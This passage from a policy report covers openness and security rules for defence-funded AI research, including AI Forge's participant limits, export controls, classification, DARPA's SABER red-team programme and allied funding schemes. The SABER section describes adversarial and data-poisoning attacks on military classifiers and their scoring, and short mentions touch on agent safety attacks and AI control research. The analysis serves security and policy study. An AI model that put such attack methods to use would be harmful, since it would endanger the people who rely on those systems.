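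The Chinese army can read a published paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it, but a collaborator also learns things that the paper leaves out. In version one of the detector, a partner at a listed university would get the code a few months early and hear which ideas had failed. In version two, the partner might also see the internal signals of an unreleased American model. A ban on collaboration therefore protects very little in version one and a lot in version two, although both could produce equally open papers.

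The universities that received the audit order have said little in public, and those that Physics World contacted didn't reply. Academic objections to such limits long predate the order. In 2004 two university associations, the Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, collected examples from 20 universities of awards whose terms gave sponsors control over publication or restricted foreign researchers. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reported to NSF in 2019 that the scale of foreign interference was poorly defined. Its report, *Fundamental Research Security*, recommended that NSF support the principles of the 1985 directive and discourage new intermediate controls on fundamental research.

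The audits also give a large university very little time, two weeks in August, to find every link between its professors and 130 institutions. Braverman and colleagues advise recipients to identify the legal authority behind the request, which suggests that the authority isn't obvious. They also advise against ending foreign relationships automatically. But a university that could lose its defence funding has good reason to end harmless partnerships as well as dangerous ones, because the Pentagon won't penalise it for excessive caution.

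The biggest potential drawback of restricting who may take part is the loss of researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied who wrote the strongest papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so nearly two-thirds had taken it abroad. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace or citizenship, and many of those who studied abroad have probably since become permanent residents or citizens.

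Students are more exposed because most foreign students hold temporary visas. Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields in the United States came from abroad. If a professor picked four students at random from that population, the chance that none of them was an international student would be

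(1/3)⁴ ≈ 1%

A professor with defence money may deliberately recruit citizens, but the figure shows how much of the field that professor has to pass over. Immigration rules add to the difficulty. From September 2026, new student visas last at most four years, according to AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026), a digest from the American Institute of Physics. Many doctorates take longer, so students may have to apply for an extension in the middle of a project.

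The statutory ban seems the most defensible of these limits, because it names institutions, applies to projects the Pentagon pays for and allows waivers. It leaves nearly all foreign researchers in American universities free to work. The audits are harder to justify as long as the department gives no reason for its choice of universities. Restrictions based on citizenship have the weakest connection to the stated threat, since they exclude refugees from the governments in question and may admit people with the ties that the matrix warns about.

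### AI Forge's limits on people

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request to universities, calls the work of AI Forge fundamental. Applicants for Pitch Day had to enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level on a government form. But the programme limits who may take part.

In June DARPA expected to restrict all key personnel, including "key research personnel", to citizens and permanent residents. According to GovSignals, the first-round rules require this only of the project's leader and co-leaders. A professor on an H-1B visa, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, may be a technical lead, and foreign students may join the team.

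Every foreign participant then needs approval, and for this purpose the programme counts US permanent residents as foreign. Each of them completes a form that includes a justification for taking part, fills in a second government form and uploads two identity documents. The team may name these people in its abstract before they are approved, but they need approval before they take part in the pitch phase. A permanent resident may lead a project once approved, while a citizen does not need this approval.

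Whether all this is consistent with "fundamental" depends on which rule one applies:

| Rule | What it asks | How AI Forge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in the 1985 directive | Do researchers ordinarily publish the results? | Consistent |
| Policy in the 1985 directive | Does a statute authorise any limit on unclassified work? | Inconsistent, unless a statute applies |
| Carter's 2010 memorandum | Did senior officials approve any limit on foreign researchers? | Inconsistent, unless they did |
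| Commerce Department export rule | Has the team met any limits on participants, and may it publish freely? | Consistent once the approvals are complete |
| State Department export rule | Do specific controls on access protect the results? | Unclear |

AI Forge should have little trouble meeting the definition of fundamental research, because it expects permissive open-source licences rather than restrictions on results.

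The directive's policy is harder to satisfy, because it covers the "conduct" of research as well as its publication. DARPA could answer that it is only choosing whom to fund. NSF limits its graduate fellowships to citizens, nationals and permanent residents, and the fellows' research is not considered restricted as a result. This is a reasonable defence of the rule on project leaders. It is weaker for the approval of other participants, because the university chooses them and the government can reject them.

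Requiring forms from every foreign student on the team makes sense only if the government wants to know who will do the research as well as who will attend Pitch Day. Only a leader or co-leader may present there, and people on temporary visas can't hold either role. DARPA might also describe the approvals as a check on visitors, since the second form asks for the event's date and location.

GovSignals cites no statute for these limits and mentions no exception under Carter's memorandum, though DARPA may have approved an exception internally. The Section 1286 ban can't be the legal basis, because it concerns institutions rather than nationality.

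The export rules matter more in practice, because a university that gets them wrong can face penalties. Many universities tell their researchers that restricting participants by nationality ends the exemption. The University of South Florida's *Export Control Exclusions* gives citizenship-based access restrictions as an example of what disqualifies research. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that accepting "foreign national controls or approvals" may have the same effect, and Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns of penalties for both the researcher and the university. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California also lists having no citizenship limits on the team as a condition. The University of South Florida, Oregon State and four SUNY campuses have joined AI Forge, so their lawyers will have to reconcile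 this advice with the programme's forms.

The universities' advice appears stricter than the Commerce rule requires. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly lists limits on the participation of non-citizens among "specific national security controls". Government-funded research under such controls still qualifies as fundamental if the team has satisfied all of them and is free to publish. The detector's code in AI Forge should therefore be exempt once the government has approved the team's foreign members and nothing else prevents publication. Until then, the university should be careful about sharing unpublished results with anyone still waiting for approval.

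The State Department's rule has no such provision. A university could argue that AI Forge restricts who joins the team but not the results, which anyone can eventually read. A cautious lawyer could reply that people kept off the team can't see the results until publication, so restricting membership also restricts access to them. The dispute affects only projects that produce technical data about weapons. A general method for finding backdoors probably isn't such data, but a study of how to fool a particular drone's targeting software might be.

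AI Forge also requires basic safeguarding, which is easier to reconcile with openness. GovSignals describes the standard as equivalent to the lowest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme. It consists of 15 precautions, such as limiting accounts to authorised users and scanning for malicious software. They protect federal contract information, meaning information from a government contract that isn't intended for public release. A project's cost estimates count as contract information, but code that the team intends to publish should not. A university that is still completing its secure environment may apply. The requirement would become a problem only if Riverside Research told teams to treat unpublished findings as contract information.

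The limit on who may lead a project may protect less than it appears to. Suppose the best person to run the detector project is an assistant professor from India on an H-1B visa. She could lead an ordinary NSF grant on the same subject, but in AI Forge a colleague with a green card would have to be the named leader and give the project at least a day a week, while she ran the work as technical lead. She would see the same data and code as she would as leader. The arrangement would add a manager to the programme and deny her the credit that early-career professors need for tenure.

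DARPA could fix most of this while keeping its checks. It could vet participants by the ties in the decision matrix, treat permanent residents like citizens and publish the legal basis for any remaining limits. Above all, each subcontract should include a written determination that the work is fundamental, since the team will need it when a contracting officer, export lawyer or journal editor asks for proof. In its June request, DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified or classified work, so some later projects may not be designated fundamental research.

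## Controlled and classified results: what may not be published

Results from a defence project that doesn't qualify as fundamental research can be unclassified but still restricted. Several controls limit the publication of unclassified results, and a single test report can fall under most of them at once.

### The steps from open to secret

Suppose the Army tests a drone's classifier and writes a report on when it mistakes tanks for lorries. These controls might apply:

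| Control | What it covers | Who decides | Who may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Anything the team wants to release | The sponsor, under the contract | The team, until the sponsor agrees |
| Export control | Technical data on weapons, and technology with civilian and military uses | The holder first; the State or Commerce Department in doubtful cases | US citizens and permanent residents; others may need a licence |
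| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Unclassified information that law or government-wide policy protects | The agency responsible for it | People with a lawful government purpose |
| Distribution statement | Defence technical documents | The Pentagon office that controls the document | The group named in the statement |
| Classification | Government information whose release could damage national security | An official with specific authority | People with a clearance and a need to know |

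Review is the mildest of these restrictions because it may end in full release. But it takes time, and a doctoral student who misses a conference deadline as a result may wait months for the next one.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the broadest category. A 2010 executive order established it to replace more than 100 labels, such as "for official use only", that agencies had created separately. The National Archives keeps a register of the permitted categories, and an official can apply the label only to information that fits one of them. The drone report would probably be "controlled technical information", which has a military or space use and carries limits on its distribution.

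Those limits appear in the distribution statement:

- **A:** anyone.
- **B:** US government agencies.
- **C:** US government agencies and their contractors.
- **D:** the Pentagon and its US contractors.
- **E:** the Pentagon only.
- **F:** whoever the controlling office approves.

The letters aren't in order of strictness, since statement C allows more readers than B. The office must also give a reason for using statements B to E. The standard reasons include export control, test results and information about vulnerabilities, all of which could apply to the drone report. Under statement D, a professor with a Pentagon contract might be able to read the report while a colleague without one could not.

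A 2009 executive order defines three levels of classification by the harm that release could cause to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only a limited number of officials can classify new information. They usually record their decisions in a classification guide, which engineers and contractors apply to their own documents.

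The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They also may not classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, but the order expressly allows them to classify the vulnerabilities of military systems. An official would therefore struggle to justify classifying a general method for finding backdoors, but could easily justify classifying the yellow square that fools a particular drone.

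### What a university must have in place

A university that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) under a defence contract normally has to meet 110 security requirements set by NIST. It scores itself, starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most requirements it does not meet, and reports the score to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' claims that they protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, self-assessments became a condition of applicable contracts on 10 November 2025, and outside assessors were to start certifying contractors that handle CUI a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended this second phase, saying that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

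The suspension of CMMC Phase 2 didn't remove the 110 requirements. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, the Pentagon still enforces them through self-assessments and some government inspections. Phase 2 was still on hold on 18 November.

An inaccurate security self-assessment can be expensive. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related companies that allegedly filed inaccurate assessments and failed to keep security plans. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. Universities face the same risk. In 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle claims about a laboratory doing cybersecurity research for DARPA and the Air Force. The university had argued that the work was open research with no confidential information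 to protect.

Universities complain that this confusion is common. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, asked the Pentagon to stop putting rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) into contracts that involve none. The association also wants legal protection for institutions that make a documented effort to comply. It argues that paperwork often costs more than the security measures, and that campus buildings are harder to secure than a contractor's offices because teaching and research share space.

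Companies make similar complaints. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) lists inconsistent marking of CUI among the concerns. At a House hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment. That is about 13% of the value of the largest first-round AI Forge project, which needs only the lowest level of security. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he also said the Pentagon's task force saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing such costs.

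Classified work requires a facility clearance for the institution, personal clearances for its managers and researchers, and government approval of the rooms and computers. A university can't set this up between winning an award and starting a one-year project.

### Why some universities refuse

In 1969 students at Stanford occupied a laboratory that did classified work, and the faculty adopted limits on secret research that remain in force. MIT keeps classified research off its main campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory.

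Cost is only one reason for such policies. Doctoral students have to show a thesis to examiners and, later, published work to employers. A professor who can't discuss a result with foreign colleagues loses some of the people most likely to find a mistake in it. Secrecy also divides a department, because some students in a laboratory can attend project meetings and others can't.

University policies against restricted research can also keep the people who understand backdoors best from working on systems in service, so the armed forces have to rely on others. Many universities compromise by putting restricted work in a separate centre, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins.

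According to Black Engineer's *STEM, University Partnerships, and Funding*, North Carolina A&T has won a $10 million Department of War grant for defence research in subjects including AI and autonomy. The grant is partly meant to increase the university's capacity for sensitive or classified research.

### SABER: attacking systems close to service

SABER, the DARPA programme that tests AI in ground vehicles and drones, uses nearly all of these controls. In its March 2025 announcement, DARPA said the Pentagon had established ways to test cybersecurity under realistic conditions but none for AI security. SABER is therefore building a red team, a group of friendly attackers, and tools that such teams can keep using.

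The programme covers AI that interprets data, such as software that recognises obstacles or targets, and excludes generative models. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that industry was testing large language models but not the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems. The red team may attack any part of the path from sensor to decision as long as the attack works through the AI, which rules out jamming a vehicle's steering directly.

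SABER runs for 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first exercise the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second it tries to make drones fail their missions. DARPA scores the team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between zero and one, and the weights θ add up to one. The team has to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

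Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first attack leaves a vehicle at 80% of its normal speed, with time (T) and cost (C) both at 0.6. R is then about 1.43, and the target is 2. The team can reach the target by cutting the vehicle's speed to 40% with T and C unchanged, or by leaving the speed at 80% and reducing both T and C to 0.2. Rewarding cheaper attacks makes sense, because an enemy with little money will look for them too. But an official who reads only that the score rose by 40% can't tell whether the vehicle is more vulnerable than before.

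Three companies have announced or received contracts worth about $12.6 million in total, roughly the cost of eight AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a copy of the federal contract record, lists 51 bids and an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. BAE Systems has the $3.9 million contract mentioned earlier. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028, matching the 24-month schedule. On that schedule, the first exercise would have begun in June 2026 and the second would start in March 2027.

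The federal record describes the competition for Lockheed Martin's contract as "basic research", but that label refers to the bidding procedure. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) calls SABER "a non-fundamental research program" and requires the agency's approval before anyone submits a paper. When a bidder asked whether a university subcontractor could do fundamental research without publication limits, DARPA gave the same answer. It relied on the exception in Ashton Carter's 2010 memorandum for work likely to reveal the performance of military systems, but applied it to the whole programme.

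The rules on people are equally strict:

- Only American organisations may take part, and a project's leader should be a cleared US citizen.
- A main contractor needs at least three managers who are US citizens with Secret clearances.
- Everyone at the exercises needs a Secret clearance or higher.
- Permanent residents, including professors and students, may do some of the unclassified work but can't see CUI or classified material.

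The announcement gave contractors 90 days after the award to get their secure facilities ready, but later answers required a main contractor to be able to store Secret data before the award. One bidder pointed out that approval for a new secure room can take more than six months. In practice, a university without such facilities could join only as a subcontractor.

What DARPA has published about SABER is fairly detailed:

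| Published | Held back |
|---|---|
| Aims, schedule, scoring formula and targets | Scores from the exercises |
| Types of vehicle and sensor | Detailed descriptions of the systems under test |
| Stages at which an attacker could interfere with an AI system | The red team's working tools and methods |
| The fact that CUI and Secret rules apply | The classification guide, which is itself CUI |

DARPA's slides for bidders carry distribution statement A. They also mark two "tear lines", one for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and one for classified material, where officials separate what different groups may see. By late November 2026 the agency didn't appear to have published any results, though the schedule called for at least two experiments by then.

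### The case for secrecy, and the replies

DARPA has not set out a full argument for SABER's secrecy, but a reasonable one would assume that weaknesses carry over from one AI system to another, that enemies read published research, and that militaries are slow to fix the weaknesses researchers find. If all three are true, publishing a weakness could give an enemy an attack that works on many systems for years.

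There is good evidence that an attack developed against one AI system can work against others. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled others trained on different data. DARPA wants SABER's attacks to work against a variety of systems, and its slides suggest that what the team learns from two machines should apply to new ones.

But shared weaknesses are also a reason to tell more people. If ten systems have the same flaw, ten teams need to know, and some may work for hospitals or allied armies that a distribution statement excludes. The premise that systems share weaknesses is also less certain outside the laboratory, which is one reason for SABER.

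Whether to withhold a weakness in a military AI system depends on how soon the enemy would find it without reading about it. Researchers have studied this for ordinary software flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. No comparable figure seems to exist for flaws in military AI.

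The third premise is plausible because the armed forces have to retrain a classifier, test it again and install it on every aircraft. Secrecy can protect these repairs, but it can also slow them. DARPA told bidders for SABER that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense", although Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* presents SABER as a programme for protecting systems, and Kitware also promises techniques to protect against attacks. The red team will give feedback to the systems' owners, but someone else has to pay for the repairs.

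A simple model combines the last two premises. Let T be the number of years a repair takes, and p the chance each year that the enemy finds the flaw unaided. If discoveries come at a steady rate, λ = −ln(1 − p), then the expected time during which the enemy can exploit an unrepaired flaw is

E = T − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

Suppose publishing the flaw would bring in outside help and cut the repair time from two years to one, but would also let the enemy exploit it immediately.

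| Policy | Repair time | Enemy's yearly chance of finding it | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 1 year | Already knows | 12 months |
| Keep secret | 2 years | 6% | 1 month |
| Keep secret | 2 years | 20% | 5 months |
| Keep secret | 2 years | 50% | 11 months |
| Keep secret, neglect the repair | 5 years | 20% | 24 months |

Secrecy works well while someone is repairing the flaw and the enemy isn't close to finding it. It fails when the owner feels no pressure to act. This favours keeping a specific weakness secret for a limited time, with a named official responsible for fixing it.

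The model leaves out one motive for secrecy. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking enemy drones were within SABER's scope. If the Pentagon wants to exploit a weakness in an enemy's systems, it has a reason to keep the weakness secret even after repairing its own systems, because publication would help the enemy make the same repair. Before officials withhold the weakness from American suppliers, they should have to decide openly, at least within the government, whether exploiting it matters more than helping those suppliers fix it.

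### The Corson report

The Corson panel, whose 1982 report preceded the White House's policy on fundamental research, faced a similar argument about the Soviet Union. A month before the report appeared, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because of Pentagon objections.

Having found that campuses were a minor source of the leaks, the panel recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States should rely on staying ahead. But it did accept limits on a few subjects. A university project could face them only if it met all four of these conditions:

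1. The technology is developing quickly, and little time separates basic science from its application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally good controls.

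Even then, the panel didn't want the government to control unclassified papers. Under its proposal, a researcher would send a manuscript to the journal and the agency at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish.

General research on attacking AI meets the first condition and perhaps the next two, but clearly fails the fourth, because Chinese researchers also publish a great deal of it. A patch that hides tanks from one American drone meets all four. The test therefore supports SABER's secrecy about particular systems much more than it supports a rule covering every paper from the programme.

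The panel's evidence is a limited guide to the present. The panel studied a rival that was mostly trying to catch up, and found that other channels, including espionage and trade, mattered much more than journals. A rival with excellent AI laboratories may learn less from any one American paper, but can use what it learns faster.

### The dispute over cryptography

In the late 1970s academics began to publish strong methods of encryption, a field that the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely controlled. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its conferences might break export law. That autumn at Cornell, Martin Hellman of Stanford followed a lawyer's advice and presented two students' papers himself to protect the students.

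In 1978 the government tried a different law, ordering George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, to keep his patent application for an encryption device secret, but it withdrew the order after protests. The Justice Department also advised that using export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own work on cryptography would be unconstitutional. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed, over Davida's dissent, a compromise under which authors could choose to send papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not order them.

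The case for secrecy was stronger than many academics knew. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break many ciphers, while developing what became the American encryption standard. The NSA wanted to keep the method secret, and IBM agreed. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. For 16 years, the American standard was protected against an attack that most other designers didn't know about. Secrecy gave the NSA an advantage but left users of weaker ciphers exposed.

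In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented essentially the same encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977. GCHQ kept his work secret but made little use of its four-year lead. The published version later protected payments on the web.

Cryptography is a better precedent for publishing research methods than for publishing flaws in individual military systems. Designers can publish everything about a cipher except the key, and a user whose key leaks can replace it in minutes. A classifier's weakness comes from its weights, and replacing those means retraining and retesting the system. This supports a longer delay before publishing a flaw in a drone, but not secrecy about the technique used to find it.

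### The detector on a drone in service

In version three of the backdoor detector, the team examines the classifier on a drone that the armed forces already use. Officials would decide the exact markings from a classification guide, but the project could divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the project | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The search method and its general code | Publish | Version one already released them |
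| Results on a stand-in classifier trained on public pictures | Publish | They describe no military system |
| The outline of the test | Publish after review | Others can copy the method |
| The drone's pictures | CUI or Secret | They may reveal sensors and locations |
| The classifier's weights | Export-controlled CUI, or Secret | An enemy could search them for patches |
| The detector's score on the real classifier | CUI or Secret | It indicates how far to trust a fielded system |
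| The patch that turns a tank into a lorry | Secret until the repair is complete | It works as an attack |
| An account of the flaw after the repair | Publish after review | Other developers can look for the same mistake |

Software is easier to separate into controlled and publishable parts than some other technical information. At the November House hearing, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing company, said that engineering drawings often lose critical details when redacted. The detector's code doesn't need to contain any of the drone's data, so the university can write and publish it while a cleared partner runs it on the aircraft.

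If the detector fails on the real classifier, the cleared partner may not be allowed to tell the university why. The university then has to improve the detector without seeing its mistakes. To help, the Army should supply a stand-in classifier with similar image sizes, labels and computing limits, but trained on harmless pictures. If a failure on the drone also appears on the stand-in, the university can study it openly.

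Leaving out a result can also reveal something. If the Army publishes clean results for nine types of drone and says nothing about the tenth, an enemy will know to look for a weakness there. The Army should decide before testing whether to publish the same short summary for every type or for none.

The contract should list the open parts from the start, set a deadline for each review and name who can settle disagreements. For the patch, it could use an existing rule that lets the official who classifies information choose an event, instead of a date, on which the secrecy ends. That event could be the installation of the corrected software on the last drone.

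## Partnerships outside the United States and sharing among allies

Allies whose drones run the same classifier share its weaknesses, so they have good reason to study those weaknesses together. But each government funds research on its own terms, and those terms affect who owns the results and which foreigners may see them.

### Britain: a security laboratory and an industry competition

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, the government provided an initial £8.22 million and expected it to attract substantial industry funding. At $1.30 to the pound, the government's contribution is about $10.7 million, the cost of seven AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. Oxford's share supports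 an initial group of ten doctoral students in five departments.

The intelligence agencies are much closer to the centre of LASR than they are to AI Forge. LASR's partners include GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, as well as Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company that deals with industry. Brian Sims, in *Security Matters*, also lists Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and reports that LASR planned to work with other countries, starting with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

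LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes how the partners divide the work. Universities do the research, companies report the problems they meet in practice, and the government works with companies to turn the findings into tools for civilian and military use.

It is hard to tell how well LASR works. In 2025 it ran a programme to help small British firms test their AI security products. *AI Security Research Showcases*, an agenda from Oxford's cyber security centre (GCSCC), lists a research event that included a Belfast talk on attacks that break the safety limits of AI agents. But in March 2026 LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* listed three research subjects and no papers, and in May LASR's home page still had Latin filler text in place of its doctoral positions. A neglected website is weak evidence about research,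 since Oxford and Belfast academics publish under their own names and GCHQ often doesn't publish at all. There is also no figure for how much industry has contributed, which matters because the government justified its funding partly by the industry contributions it would attract.

*Frontier AI Discovery* describes a competition from Innovate UK, the UK government's innovation agency, with secure AI for national security and defence as one of its four themes. The first phase offered at least £2.5 million for feasibility studies costing £25,000 to £50,000 each. If the agency approves the business case, successful teams can then apply for a second phase worth at least £50 million.

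Second-phase projects will cost £5 million to £10 million and last 24 to 32 months. Large organisations must account for 30% to 40% of the cost, small and medium-sized firms for more than 30%, and universities for 20% to 30%. These are shares of the work, and a grant will cover part of each. Suppose an £8 million project gives 35% of the work to a large company, 40% to small firms and 25% to a university. If the first-phase grant rates still applied (50%, 70% and 80% respectively), the government would pay

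(£2.8m × 0.5) + (£3.2m × 0.7) + (£2.0m × 0.8) = £5.24m

This is about two-thirds of the cost, and £50 million would support nine such projects across the four themes, with perhaps two or three for defence.

Innovate UK and AI Forge take opposite approaches to free-riding. AI Forge expects teams to release their results under a permissive licence. Innovate UK won't fund projects unless they produce intellectual property that the participants can defend, so a team that planned to give away its backdoor detector would struggle to win funding. The British approach gives companies a stronger reason to invest, but makes it less likely that an ally's laboratory will get such a detector.

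The competition also requires all work, including subcontracted work, to be done in Britain, and excludes projects that develop fully autonomous targeting. First-phase projects could start on 1 October 2026 and must finish by 31 January 2027, so nobody can judge the results yet.

### The Alignment Project: company money in a civilian fund

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, runs the Alignment Project, a civilian fund with a much more international membership. The fund pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, including ways to control systems that try to do something else. This work overlaps with AI Forge's research on AI control, but the armed forces are not the customer.

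AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million total, an average of £450,000 per project, includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition backing the fund, alongside charities and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. This is the clearest public case of rival AI companies paying into a government-run fund for research they don't carry out.

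Companies that pay for research may want a say in which projects are chosen. According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI said its money would not influence selection. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written before OpenAI joined, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, alongside an independent panel's review. Both can be true if OpenAI chose not to score applications. AISI could clear this up by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether any company scored proposals to study its own models.

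The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, publishes the standard agreement for the projects it funds itself. Other members of the coalition may use different terms. Under DSIT's agreement:

- The researchers own what they produce.
- The government gets a free, permanent licence to use, publish and even sell the material.
- Researchers need consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to the government.
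- Either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice.

The confidentiality clause shouldn't prevent researchers from publishing their findings, because the findings belong to them. The six-week notice period is a bigger problem, because it is far too short for a university that has hired someone for a two-year study. JUMP 2.0's five-year agreements, with a review halfway through, are a much better example.

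The fund's future is uncertain. AISI first said that a second round would open in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't mention how much will go to outside researchers.

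### The European Defence Fund: shared money with a border around it

The European Defence Fund has €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, with €2.7 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development. At a recent count, it had funded 224 projects. It can cover the full cost of research but normally only a fifth of the cost of a prototype, because governments are expected to pay for the equipment they want.

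The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) sets the rules for the European Defence Fund. It excludes basic research, which other EU programmes support, but allows "defence-oriented fundamental research" that is likely to help with a recognised or expected problem. A study of how to detect backdoors in military classifiers would probably qualify, but a general study of how neural networks represent concepts probably would not.

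A consortium normally needs at least three independent organisations from three different member states or associated countries, and Norway is the only associated country, according to Mondaq's guide for applicants. Some calls for disruptive technologies accept two organisations. Participants must have their management in the EU or an associated country, and no outside country or company may control them. A foreign-controlled firm can still take part if its host government guarantees that the owner can't restrict the project or obtain its sensitive information. Only the European Commission checks eligibility, according to a study by IRSEM, the French military's research institute.

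If a Greek university, a German drone maker and a Norwegian sensor company applied to the European Defence Fund to build a backdoor detector, a British university could advise them at its own expense under certain conditions, but could not receive money from the fund. The Paris office of an American AI company would need the French government's guarantee to receive funding.

The fund won't pay to upgrade existing equipment if a foreign government's restrictions on earlier information would prevent the work. If the drone's software came with American export conditions, the US government might be able to decide whether a European army could receive the improved version. This gives the consortium a strong reason to use European or open-weight models, even if an American company's model is better.

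Participants own the results of research but can't freely transfer them abroad. According to IEU Monitoring's *Answer to a written question* (2021), which reprints the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission will demand its money back if participants transfer ownership to an outside country or company against the EU's security interests. A consortium that received €10 million would lose money by selling its detector for €6 million, but if it sold for €30 million, it could repay the grant and keep €20 million. Repayment therefore doesn't rule out a profitable sale, and the firm barrier is the national export licence that a military product would usually need anyway.

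Governments learn about the research through a "special report", which the European Union defines as an account of a project's aims, tests, results and possible defence uses. The report must state who owns the intellectual property but needn't disclose its content. National authorities receive it under confidentiality rules, so the Portuguese navy can learn that a detector exists and how it performed without getting the code. Outsiders usually see much less, which makes it hard to judge whether the fund's AI projects have made any system more robust.

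### Confiance.ai: a shipbuilder and a carmaker share the tools

France took a less military approach. Confiance.ai, a national programme that ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million, brought together defence manufacturers such as Thales and Naval Group, civilian ones such as Renault, Valeo and Air Liquide, and the public research bodies CEA and Inria. SystemX, a technology institute that the state and industry jointly fund, coordinated the work.

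The companies had similar problems in very different products. Renault, for instance, wanted to use AI to inspect photographs of welds. It needs to know when the classifier's answer is uncertain, which part of the photograph the answer relied on, and whether the classifier still works when the lighting changes. A shipbuilder such as Naval Group needs to know the same things about software that reads sonar. Renault and Naval Group don't compete, so they could share methods without helping a rival, and Naval Group could benefit from tests on welds without showing anyone its sonar recordings.

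This solves a problem AI Forge has left open, because manufacturers know exactly what evidence they need before they can use a model. It also shows that commercial demand for trustworthy AI is larger than DARPA's argument suggests, since car and aircraft makers, unlike most chatbot companies, have to satisfy safety regulators.

The programme published a method for engineering trustworthy AI and a catalogue of software tools, some of them open source, and its members set up a European association to maintain them. That is a better public record of output than the British laboratory or the European fund has produced. But there doesn't appear to be an independent study of whether the tools caught flaws the companies would otherwise have missed, or whether they helped a French defence system enter service.

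### When results cross a border

A published paper can be shared anywhere, but controlled technical data normally needs an export licence, even between close allies. Australia, Britain and the United States have removed much of this requirement among themselves under AUKUS, their 2021 defence pact. The US Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024. The State Department's exemption for weapons and their technical data took effect on 1 September 2024, and Britain and Australia introduced matching arrangements.

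The State Department's exemption has several conditions:

- The sender and the recipient must be authorised users. American organisations register with the State Department, while British and Australian ones go through vetting that involves both governments.
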